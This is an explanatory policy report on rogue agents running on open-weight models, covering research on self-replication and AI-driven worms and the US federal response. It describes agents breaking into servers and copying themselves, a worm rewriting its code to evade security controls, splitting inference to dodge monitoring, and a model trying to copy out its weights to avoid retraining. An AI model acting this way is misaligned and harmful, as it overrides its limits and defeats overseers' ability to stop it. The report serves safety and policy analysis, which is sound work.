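# Responding to rogue AI agents built on open-weight models when no developer controls them

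## What does it mean for an agent to have no controlling developer?

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, called weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter a copy. An AI agent is a model joined to software that lets it take actions over many steps, such as running commands or using accounts. An agent is rogue when it keeps acting in ways that no responsible person intends or can stop, whether it began by accident or was released on purpose. If the agent depends on a closed model, which runs on its maker's own computers, the maker can stop the agent by refusing to serve it. A company with this power is called a controlling developer. If the agent runs on downloaded weights, no company has this power. A government that wants to stop the agent must then work through the people who own the machines, whoever started the agent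 and anyone who understands the model.

Specialists class the worst outcomes from rogue agents as "loss of control". The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines this as a state in which an AI system has diverged so far from its authorised constraints that the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the result. If this happens with a closed model, the company behind it is a second line of defence, but an open-weight model may have no one in that role.

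### Weights, inference and the software around a model

Weights are numbers stored in files. Running them to produce output is called inference, and an agent needs inference for every decision. The surrounding software sends the model the goal, the record so far and a list of available tools, all as text. The model returns text naming the next action, and the software carries it out, adds the result to the record and sends everything back. Without inference, the agent can't make new decisions, although programs it has already started may keep running.

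OpenClaw, an agent program that drew wide attention in early 2026, is a good example. It has a central server and a set of plain text memory files, which both the user and the agent can edit. *Agents Unleashed* describes these files as covering the user, the agent's identity, its rules of behaviour, its tools and when it should connect to other applications. Plug-ins called skills give the agent access to files, the web and the command line, and Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenClaw, unlike an ordinary app, chooses when to use them and how to chain them together. An operator can replace the model and keep the same memory, accounts and standing instructions, so the model only partly determines how an agent will behave.

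A downloaded copy of an open-weight model can run without any connection to its publisher. OpenAI's help pages explain that users run its open-weight gpt-oss models on their own infrastructure, and that the company does not serve them through ChatGPT or its API, the interface other programs use to send requests to a model. In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI acknowledges that once the weights are released it can neither add mitigations nor "revoke access". *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a closed model, GPT-4o. In April 2025 outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the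 largest site for sharing models.

A company can control a model at first and then lose that control by releasing the weights. Willison (2026) noted at the time, in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, that the Chinese firm Moonshot had put the model on its own API on October 23, 2026 and promised the weights by November 4. During those twelve days, Moonshot could still have withdrawn the model. Since then, it has controlled only what its customers do with the model on Moonshot's servers.

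### The parties to an incident

The *weight publisher* released the files and has no technical control over the copies. A *modifier* may have altered the weights, usually by fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples), and perhaps shared the result. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The *operator* started this particular agent and normally supplied its instructions, accounts and money. A *hosting provider* is a company whose computers, network or model-access service the agent runs on. An agent can have several, since its software may sit on a virtual machine rented from one firm while it pays another to run the model. The *victim* is anyone the agent harms, including the owner of a machine it has broken into, who may be hosting it without knowing.

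One person can fill several of these roles. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model and runs it at home is its modifier, operator and host. A model that has passed through many hands in several countries is a bigger problem, because no one is obviously responsible for it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats responsibility for harmful modifications as an open question. That view deserves some weight because the framework was produced jointly by Concordia AI, a Beijing-linked safety organisation, and Z.ai, which publishes the GLM family of open-weight models. The framework does cite one partial answer, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats a modifier as the model's provider once the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

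### What a controlling developer can do, and who can do it instead

| Power of a controlling developer | Who holds it when the weights are open | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stop inference | The operator, or the hosting provider whose machines run that copy | Ends one copy only; no outside firm can do it if the operator owns the hardware |
| Revoke keys | A model-access service, if the agent buys inference there | An agent with its own copy of the weights needs no model key |
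| Suspend accounts | Each email, cloud, payment or code-sharing platform, for its own accounts | Each sees a fragment, and the agent may open new accounts |
| Read logs | The operator, and hosting providers as far as they keep records | A full record of the agent's prompts and actions may not exist |
| Identify the user | Hosting providers and platforms, from sign-up and payment details | Details may be false, or belong to a victim |
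| Explain the model | The publisher's staff; outside researchers and government testers who download it | Alterations may have made the running copy a different model |
| Retrain it | Anyone with the skill and hardware can produce a corrected version | Nobody can make existing copies adopt it |

Most of these powers are split among hosting providers. A controlling developer can connect a suspicious request to an account, the account to a payment card, and the card to everything else that customer has asked for. No hosting provider can see all of this. Tse and colleagues reach a similar position from the publisher's side, arguing that identity checks and usage monitoring shift to the sites that distribute models and the firms that deploy them, and that these are the main controls left. A distribution site can take down a model's page and slow new downloads, but this has no effect on an agent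 that is already running.

Explaining the model is the exception, because open weights make it easier. CAISI, the AI testing body within the US standards agency NIST, examined Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and published its own judgement that the model "probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model" at its release. CAISI didn't need Z.ai's cooperation to get the weights. Outsiders rarely have that much access to a closed model.

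### Cases in order of difficulty

An agent is easiest to respond to when it calls a closed model on the model developer's servers. The developer can cut off the agent's account, read what passed through it and change the model for every user at once, even without knowing who operates the agent.

A developer whose model weights are stolen cannot shut down the thief's copy, but its staff still know the model from training it, and it has the test records and strong commercial reasons to help. At first there may also be only one stolen copy to find, but copies can spread quickly. In early 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA on a public forum about a week after Meta began sharing them, only with approved researchers. After that, the situation was little different from an open release.

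When a model is open from the start, searching for copies is pointless because they are everywhere and legal to hold, so responders focus on the particular agent. If its operator is known and still in control of it, a phone call may be enough, and many such incidents will be less serious than the theft of a model. If the operator refuses to cooperate, the problem is harder because the authorities need legal power over the operator or the host, and they have no developer to ask instead.

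The problem is worse when nobody can find the operator. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun published an article attacking a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python plotting library, who had rejected its code. According to the maintainer's account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator later came forward anonymously. The operator had run the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, mostly sent it messages of five to ten words, and switched between models from several providers, so no one company saw everything it was doing. The agent kept running for six days after the article appeared. The maintainer estimated a 75% chance that the agent had written the article without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent at all.

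The episode is modest evidence about agents with no controlling developer, because the models may well have been closed and the operator could have shut the system down at any time. It does show that ordinary precautions are enough to hide an operator, and that splitting inference between providers can defeat each provider's monitoring.

The authorities may know who operates an agent, but contacting that person does not help if they have lost control of it, for instance because the agent has copied itself to other machines (a possibility that researchers have begun to test). This is a different problem from finding an unknown operator, because stopping the agent requires access to every machine it uses.

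The last complication is a foreign publisher, which adds less difficulty than one might expect, because an American publisher could not switch off the copies either. But a foreign publisher may withhold help, such as quick answers from the people who trained the model, unpublished test results, and records of its own API customers. American authorities have less leverage to get these from a company in Beijing than from one in San Francisco. The hardest incident would combine a foreign publisher with an altered model and an operator who is unknown or powerless. That combination is plausible, since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

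### What a publisher can still offer

Model cards, technical reports and evaluation data tell an investigator what the original model could do and how it tended to behave. Test results are more useful when they cover altered copies. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that, before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and found that it still fell short of OpenAI's closed model o3. An investigator facing an unknown gpt-oss variant would therefore have a rough upper limit on its capabilities in those two areas, at least if it was modified with the methods of the time. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose publisher had reported such tests before release.

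Staff expertise is harder to replace. The people who trained a model know what went into it and may be able to tell whether an unfamiliar variant descends from it. Some publishers embed watermarks in the weights to help trace such variants, and researchers can also infer a model's ancestry by comparing weights, but Tse and colleagues warn that a determined modifier can defeat both methods. They also suggest that developers monitor abuse on comparable hosted systems for clues about how people are using downloaded copies. All of this can inform a response, but it doesn't stop an agent.

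### How capable the downloadable models are

In late 2026 the best open-weight models trail the best publicly available closed ones by roughly three to six months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag as the time since a public closed model first reached its score on a common index. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, so open-weight models are probably further behind the strongest systems in existence.

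The lag in hacking ability, which matters more for a rogue agent, looks somewhat longer. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The models' built-in refusals barely hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes declined a task, but asking again a few times was enough to get it to comply. By October the research group Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 leading the open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned published but not yet distributed security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each. Both estimates predate the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

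For now, model size limits where a runaway agent can run. Kimi K3.1 Pro has three trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, its weights would fill about 1.5 terabytes of memory, so running it requires data-centre hardware and, for most operators, a hosting provider. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the abilities of frontier models within a year or less. Any control that hosting providers have over agents at a given level of ability will therefore tend to weaken over about the same period.

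### The argument that nobody has a plan

Research on keeping AI systems under control mostly assumes an organisation that wants to keep control and will make some sacrifices to do so. It restricts what the model can access, monitors what it does and halts deployment if tests go badly. People who download weights don't have to do any of this, and if enough people download them, some won't. The common reply is that closed models stay ahead, so the leading companies will encounter dangerous behaviour first and the rest of the world will have time to prepare. This works only if the company reports what it sees, experts agree that it is serious, other publishers hold back their weights, and governments deal with any that don't. A lead of a few months leaves very little time for all of this, and a failure at any step is permanent.

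It seems reasonable for research on controlling models to focus on careful developers, because control methods are useful only to someone willing to apply them. Careful developers will also usually have the stronger models, which can help defend against a rogue one. Defenders can use open models too, as Hugging Face did when it used GLM-5.2 against an intrusion in 2026. But this doesn't solve the practical problem, because even a capable defender needs somebody with the authority to act on other people's machines.

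The policy documents closest to the subject mostly do not address that problem. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, recommended that the federal government gather evidence on open-weight models and compare it with set thresholds to decide when to change its policy towards them. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models does not cover open ones so far. Tse and colleagues deliberately leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they find no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than proprietary release does. Open release may not make loss of control more frequent, but it can still make it much harder to end. Under their framework, mitigation has to shift to the wider ecosystem if a released model turns out to be unacceptably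 dangerous. The post-release measures they describe are techniques for tracing models and their output, and controls at distribution sites, but an agent that already has its copy of the weights can keep running despite both.

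## Can open-weight agents already spread and keep themselves running?

In 2026 researchers showed that agents running on open-weight models can break into other computers, install working copies of themselves there and have those copies do the same. The test machines had known weaknesses and no active defences. None of the main experiments tested the agents against people trying to remove them, so the evidence that agents can spread is much better than the evidence that they can keep themselves running.

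An agent needs four abilities to keep running without help. It has to obtain computing power, by renting it or breaking into machines. It has to copy itself onto that hardware and get the copy working. It has to survive attempts to remove it once owners and hosting providers notice it. And unless it steals everything it uses, it has to get money to pay for it. If an agent can copy itself but can't survive removal attempts, getting rid of it is a familiar kind of clean-up job. If it can do both, responders have to deal with every infected machine quickly.

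### Early tests took the problem in pieces

In 2024 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published an analysis of what it called rogue replication. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) credits METR with defining agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat.

The following year, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that measure four parts of self-replication: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of its developer's systems, setting up copies on new hardware, and keeping them running there for long periods. They found that the best models of the time were good at obtaining computing power, for instance by navigating cloud companies' ordering systems, but struggled to set up copies on it and keep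 their access. They concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. An agent built on an open-weight model doesn't need the second of these abilities, because anyone can download the weights.

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a February 2026 risk report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues tested whether agents would copy themselves without being told to. They put 21 model variants, all from 2024 and 2025, in charge of keeping their own service available on a computing cluster while an automated process kept shutting down running instances. To succeed, an agent had to notice the losses and set up a separate copy outside the group under attack. Told only to stay available, 18 of the 21 variants started extra instances in at least some trials, but few set up a copy outside that group. Thirteen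 of the 15 open-weight variants never did. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in 50% of trials and one version of Qwen3-32B in 10%, while the best closed model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded in 70%. Mistral Small started new instances in every trial but always left them inside the group that was being shut down.

These agents already had permission to use the cluster, so they did not have to break in, and the models are now far behind the best open-weight ones. Their low scores are therefore poor evidence of what agents can do at the end of 2026. It is more interesting that the agents would multiply, because an operator could trigger this with an innocent instruction.

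While these results came in, the largest AI companies were giving autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues record that Anthropic once listed it as a trigger for stricter safeguards but removed it in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a release.

### Breaking in and making a working copy

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole process, from break-in to working copy. A single prompt told their agents to break into a named server and install a complete copy there, including the model's weights and the agent software. The researchers had built the servers' web applications with one easily exploited weakness each. A run counted as a success if the copied model answered requests on its new machine.

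The team tested four open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family and six closed models. Because their weights stay with their developers, the closed models could not copy themselves and instead installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B. The table gives the results against the same first target.

| Model | Weights | Working copies, out of runs without a refusal | Success rate | Rate if refusals count as failures |
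|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Open | 4 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Open | 0 of 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-5.1 | Closed | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0% |
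| GPT-5 | Closed | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |

For an open-weight model, the rate without refusals better indicates what a determined operator could achieve, because the Qwen models refused inconsistently and anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. The table's comparison between open and closed models is rough. The two groups used different agent software, and the open models could hand the copying over to a second agent, which the closed models did not do.

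Breaking in was the easier part, at least on targets like these. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the server in all 36 of its runs but produced only two working copies. Qwen3.5-122B gained control in 30 of 47 runs and produced nine. Because Opus 4 already gained control every time, the improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 came entirely from moving the model and getting it to run. These are ordinary system administration tasks, and developers have strong commercial reasons to make their models better at them.

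The copies could then attack other machines. When the researchers gave a new target to a copy that Qwen3.5-122B had set up, it produced another working copy in 9% of runs, and the rate fell to 6% at the next stage. The researchers also ran one demonstration on four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Starting from a single prompt, Qwen3.6-27B took over the other three machines one after another in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human involvement. The researchers stopped it there, with the last copy ready to continue.

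At success rates of 6% or 9%, a chain in which each copy made only one attempt would usually die out almost immediately, but a real agent could keep trying and could attack many machines at once. The demonstration did not test the search for victims. Each machine already had the name of the next target, and each target had a GPU, the kind of processor that runs large models, with enough memory for the weights. The applications also exposed login details in a way that real ones seldom do. Air and colleagues think that finding reachable, vulnerable GPU servers would probably be the main bottleneck for an agent on the open internet.

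### A worm that chose its own attacks

A worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to another without human help. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so defenders can stop them by fixing the flaws those attacks exploit. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a prototype that used an open-weight model to work out a separate attack for each machine it encountered. The paper does not name the model, which dates from 2025, fits on a single data-centre GPU and was used unaltered.

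The team, based mainly at the University of Toronto, released the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including Linux servers, Windows systems and connected devices. The worm had no prior knowledge of the network and no human help. On average over 15 seven-day runs, it correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, took administrator control of 23.1 machines and started working copies on 20.4, or 62% of the network. (The paper also gives 73.8% as the share of the network taken over, but that is 23.1 as a percentage of the 31.3 weaknesses; the share of all 33 machines is 70%.) In two runs, the worm reached a seventh generation of copies.

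Only 44% of the worm's attempts to take control of a machine succeeded. The rest usually failed because the model chose a sensible approach but made mistakes in the code. The worm made up for this by trying again from other machines. It added about three machines a day, which is slow compared with the worst conventional worms. WannaCry hit hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017. But the network had only 33 machines, which left little room for faster growth, so this rate is weak evidence of how the worm would behave on a large network.

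The worm's success against new flaws is the most worrying result for defenders. Guan and colleagues added three machines with vulnerabilities that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. Given the published information about these vulnerabilities, the worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. An organisation that installs security updates once a month would be exposed to such an attacker for weeks each time a new flaw became public.

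The researchers built software to supply the worm with the technical knowledge a small model lacks, and tools that did much of the work of installing a copy. With these tools, the worm copied itself in 88% of cases once it controlled a machine. In Palisade's experiments, the model had to do more of this work itself, so the two success rates aren't comparable.

The main runs also used a shared pool of the researchers' own GPUs for inference. Guan and colleagues tested separately whether the worm could set up its model on a captured GPU machine, and it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. The evidence that the worm can spread and the evidence that it can run on stolen hardware therefore come from different experiments. It would be surprising if the worm couldn't do both together at all, but it might well spread more slowly.

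Twenty-eight of the 33 machines had no GPU, so the copies on them sent their requests to a model running elsewhere. This makes many more machines worth infecting. Responders can start with the few computers that run the model, because these determine what all the others do. But if the worm loses one GPU machine, it can switch to another, including one outside the network it is attacking.

### Cheap connected devices

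The shortage of vulnerable GPU servers is probably the strongest physical limit on an agent that runs on stolen hardware. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, Zhou and Freeman concluded that small models may be only months away from spreading without such servers, across devices such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes.

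Researchers have tested whether everyday devices can run a useful model. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android television boxes costing about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the model, but together the boxes, worth about $825, ran it slowly. In a different test, a nine-billion-parameter model got inference working on eight of nine types of hardware.

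The other part tested whether an agent could spread across eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. The agent had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and get a model working on each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in four of five trials, and no other open-weight model in the test completed every step. Smaller models could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them. Their later copies did better when earlier ones had left them notes. Success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84%.

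The open model that could spread was larger than the one that ran on the boxes. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and think small self-copying agents may be possible soon after. This is an extrapolation, but it is consistent with how quickly small models have caught up in other areas.

They also expect such an agent to spread slowly, with the number of copies doubling over days. Even so, if the number doubled every three days, 100 infected devices would become about 100,000 in a month, unless owners cleaned them faster than the agent infected new ones, and few people check their televisions for malware.

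The study drew immediate criticism. In a post that Nolan quotes, Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, pointed out that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, that the agents had explicit orders to spread, and that the target machines required no login. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also notes that the tests left out some security steps. The missing login is the most serious of these points because it means the agents did not have to break in. Palisade and the Toronto team did test break-ins, but mostly on servers and with models too large for a television box. A demonstration with a small model on real devices with their normal protections in place would answer Kurtzer's criticism, but none of these experiments provides one.

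### Surviving removal

Guan and colleagues argue that their worm has no single point of failure, because if defenders clean some of the machines, copies elsewhere can keep running and reinfect them. This follows from its design, but no defender was cleaning machines in the main runs. The network also had no antivirus software, no active firewall and no endpoint detection (software that watches a computer for signs of an attack). To avoid producing something dangerous, the team left out features that would have hidden the worm or made it harder to delete, but a criminal group would include them.

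Without being instructed to, the worm rewrote its own code several times after failed attempts, sometimes to get around security controls on the machine it occupied. This behavior bears directly on removal. The researchers concluded that protection has to sit somewhere the agent can't reach, and that investigators can't trust records the agent has written. To count infected machines, they inspected each one independently.

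Copying itself quickly may help an agent survive attempts to remove it. In Palisade's experiments each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, which Air and colleagues compare with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intrusion. The comparison is a little unfair, since the ten days cover stealthy intrusions by skilled people, and an agent that moves 119 gigabytes of weights onto a server and then keeps its GPU busy is much easier to notice. It would stand out less in a company that runs AI models every day, where large transfers and busy GPUs are normal. The copies also differed in how they arrived and how they were set up, which would make it harder to write a single rule that detects them all.

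### Paying its way

The evidence is thinnest on money. In all of these experiments the researchers provided the hardware, and no agent had to earn anything.

An agent that runs entirely on stolen computers may not need to pay for computing power. Guan and colleagues stress that each new infection costs the attacker nothing. But an agent that does pay is in some ways harder to notice, because no victims will complain about a slow machine. By the prices that Air and colleagues give, the single GPU that runs Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day, and the pair needed for Qwen3.5-122B costs $120 to $192 a day. A modest fraud could cover that. An agent would find it harder to keep paying without a person's help, because it would repeatedly have to open accounts that providers accept, get paid, hold on to the money and renew before the server shuts down.

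### Who gives the order

Almost all of these agents spread because someone told them to. The main exception is the Shanghai test, where the instruction was only to keep a service running. Air and colleagues cite a December 2025 trends report by the AI Security Institute, which found that measured self-replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The report recorded no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. Other researchers have provoked attempts under special conditions. Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% otherwise.

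This makes an accidental outbreak less likely for now, but it offers little protection against a deliberate one. An operator can instruct an agent to spread, and then the agent's own inclinations hardly matter. Attackers have already delegated most of the work in other operations to agents. Guan and colleagues cite an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic, in which a manipulated copy of its coding agent Claude Code carried out 80% to 90% of the attack by itself, including finding weaknesses and stealing data. Anthropic could cut that agent off because it ran on a closed model.

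### Are ordinary security controls enough?

Sceptics accept that the experiments worked but doubt that they would work elsewhere. Specialists quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* objected mainly that modern models are huge, and that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would generate a lot of suspicious traffic. One said that a system as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate at present, and that people using AI to attack others are a more immediate worry than rogue agents roaming the internet.

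The size objection holds for the largest models but is weaker for the ones that succeeded in these tests. In Palisade's results, a model with 27 billion parameters did better than one with 122 billion, partly because it was newer. Most machines in the Toronto network never received a model. The weights also don't have to cross the victim's internal network, because in some of Palisade's runs the agent chose to download a fresh copy from Hugging Face. That is still a large transfer, which a company monitoring its network could spot.

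Monitoring is a better argument for the sceptics, because the experiments did not test it. Every target in the Palisade and Toronto experiments had a known weakness, and none had the defences a careful company would install. An agent that succeeds in 44% of its attempts on vulnerable machines will do much worse where most machines are secure, and each failed attempt gives someone a chance to notice the agent. On a well-run network, ordinary controls would probably stop or at least contain agents this capable.

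Many networks, however, are not well run. In 2017 WannaCry disrupted Britain's National Health Service by exploiting a flaw for which a patch had been available for months. Ordinary controls would have protected the organisations it hit. A worm can spread through machines that lack these controls, and one that can adapt its attacks can infect more of them. The sceptics' argument is therefore more reassuring for a bank with a security team than for a government, which also has to worry about unpatched servers in small firms and cheap devices that their makers no longer update.

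Defenders will also improve. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who was not directly involved in the worm study, said the same technology can find and repair the weaknesses a worm would exploit (Mogensen, 2026, *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns as it spreads*). Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their own prototype to do this. The benefit depends on whether owners install the repairs, and those most at risk are often the slowest to act.

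*Report Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* asked experts how the outlook would change if the ability to build such worms became widely available. In that scenario, their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more in damage during 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The sample was small and the evidence fragmentary, so the direction of these estimates is more reliable than their size. The experts disagreed about which release policies and safeguards would best reduce the risk.

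## Which federal agency would take charge?

As of December 2026, no statute, executive order or public plan appears to give any federal agency the specific job of stopping a runaway AI system. Proposals to give the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) shutdown powers have not become law. By default, the government would use its system for responding to cyberattacks, which divides the work among three agencies, none of which commands the others. The FBI would pursue whoever or whatever was causing the harm. CISA, the cybersecurity agency within DHS, would help the victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence would supply intelligence.

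The White House chose this default in its 2025 AI Action Plan, which called for agencies to build AI incidents into "existing incident response doctrine" and gave much of that work to the standards agency NIST. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) describes how NIST and CAISI had started on it. The paper sorts AI incidents into attacks on AI systems and harm from an AI system's misuse or malfunction. A rogue agent belongs in the second group, but the paper's examples of that group range from help with bioweapons to hallucinations, and none is an agent that nobody can stop. In May 2026, Raunak and Cihon were still asking whether the existing guidance was sufficient.

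### How the cyber system divides the work

The rules come from the Obama administration's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), usually called Presidential Policy Directive 41. It defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that actually or imminently jeopardises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of computers, networks, the information on them or the physical infrastructure they control. The definition does not require a human attacker, so a break-in by an AI agent acting on its own would meet it.

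A cyber incident is "significant" if it is likely to do demonstrable harm to the country's economy, national security or foreign relations, to public confidence, or to Americans' health, safety or civil liberties. Related incidents can qualify as a group, so an agent could cause a significant incident by doing a little damage on each of several thousand machines.

Federal agencies respond to any cyber incident along several lines at once. *Threat response* means investigating, identifying who is responsible, linking related incidents, finding further victims and disrupting the attack. In a significant incident, the Justice Department leads this work through the FBI and a joint investigative task force. *Asset response* means giving victims technical help, identifying others at risk and limiting the damage. DHS leads this work, now through CISA. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence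 leads intelligence support through its Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center. A private victim mostly handles its own business problems, such as keeping its services running and telling its customers.

The directive puts the Justice Department in charge of threat response on the grounds that significant incidents "will often involve at least the possibility of a nation-state actor". This reasoning would hold in the early days of a rogue agent incident, when nobody could yet rule out a foreign government, but less well once investigators concluded that no one was directing the agent.

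### How a Unified Coordination Group forms

In a significant incident, the agencies coordinate through a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. Senior National Security Council officials can order one, as can the Cyber Response Group, a standing interagency committee chaired by the White House. Any two agencies that regularly sit on that committee can also request one. A group must form if the incident affects infrastructure where DHS has determined that a cyber incident could cause catastrophic regional or national harm. After the SolarWinds espionage campaign was discovered in December 2020, the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence formed such a group, with support from the National Security Agency.

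Forming the group does not change any agency's legal powers or chain of command, and each agency keeps control of its own people and equipment unless agency heads agree otherwise. If members can't settle a dispute, it goes to the Cyber Response Group and, if necessary, to more senior officials. Under the Obama administration's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), the group dissolves when the response no longer needs more than one agency or any special coordination. The chair of the Cyber Response Group must then order a review of the response, with a report due within 30 days.

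### Are these rules still current?

Directive 41 appears to remain in force, although presidents can replace such directives without Congress and sometimes do so in secret. The National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which sets out how agencies and companies should work together under the directive, dates from 2016. The National Cybersecurity Strategy called for a new version by the end of 2024 (CISA, 2023), but that version is almost two years overdue.

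In December 2024, CISA released a draft *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), which it said would account for significant changes in policy and cyber operations since 2016. The draft is marked "pre-decisional", and its references are current only to October 2024. In August 2025, after the comment period had closed, CISA was still presenting the update as a draft. It does not appear to have published a final version since, so the 2016 plan is probably still in effect. The draft keeps the same main lines of effort, and using one plan rather than the other would probably not change who leads. But both plans predate the experiments in which open-weight agents copied themselves from machine to machine.

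### Applying the system to an agent with no known operator

Suppose a small engineering firm finds its GPU server running a language model the firm never installed, and the software around the model is probing other companies' networks. The firm calls the FBI. At this point the case looks like an ordinary intrusion, and the FBI would treat it as one. Whichever federal agency hears first must quickly notify the others. More reports then arrive from other states. If the agent varies its attacks as the Toronto worm did, the break-ins will have little in common. Until someone links them, each may look too small to count as significant.

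The FBI and CISA can start work without anyone declaring a significant incident. Directive 41 does not assign any one official to decide whether an incident is significant, and in practice agencies decide this when they form a coordination group. Separately, the Cyber Response and Recovery Act of 2021 lets the Secretary of Homeland Security declare a significant incident after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's senior cyber adviser. The declaration gives CISA access to a special response fund, for which Congress provided $100 million over five years. The fund pays for help to victims, but the declaration gives the government no power to shut down anyone's machine.

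The FBI could open a case without a suspect, because a break-in is evidence of a possible crime even if a machine carried it out. Investigators would look for the earliest infected computer and trace the accounts and payments behind it. If they found an operator who had told the AI agent to spread, the case would become an ordinary prosecution. A careless operator would be harder to prosecute, because the main federal hacking law mostly punishes people who gain access knowingly or intentionally. In that case, there might be no one to charge with hacking, even if the damage extended across the country.

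The FBI would still have a role, since threat response under the directive includes reducing the immediate threat and national security investigations, as well as collecting evidence. But some of the FBI's strongest tools, including court-authorised removal of software from other people's machines, depend on criminal procedure. The legal basis for using them may weaken as the evidence points more clearly to an accident. Finding the operator may also achieve little if the operator can no longer control the agent, so efforts to disrupt the agent can't wait until the operator is identified.

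CISA has the most authority when the victims are civilian federal agencies, because it can issue them binding instructions. Other victims can decline its help. If there were thousands of victims, CISA could not visit each one. It would have to publish technical signs of infection and rely on internet companies, hosting providers and industry groups to pass them on. A 2021 law lets CISA subpoena internet providers to identify the owners of vulnerable systems in critical infrastructure, but excludes home computers and residential internet-connected devices. If an agent spread through cheap television boxes, as Anthropic's researchers think may soon be possible, most owners would get little more than a public warning.

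If a rogue agent broke into a hosting provider's servers, the provider is a victim and CISA can offer help. But if the agent rented the servers and paid on time, it is a customer, and the provider may see no need for help.

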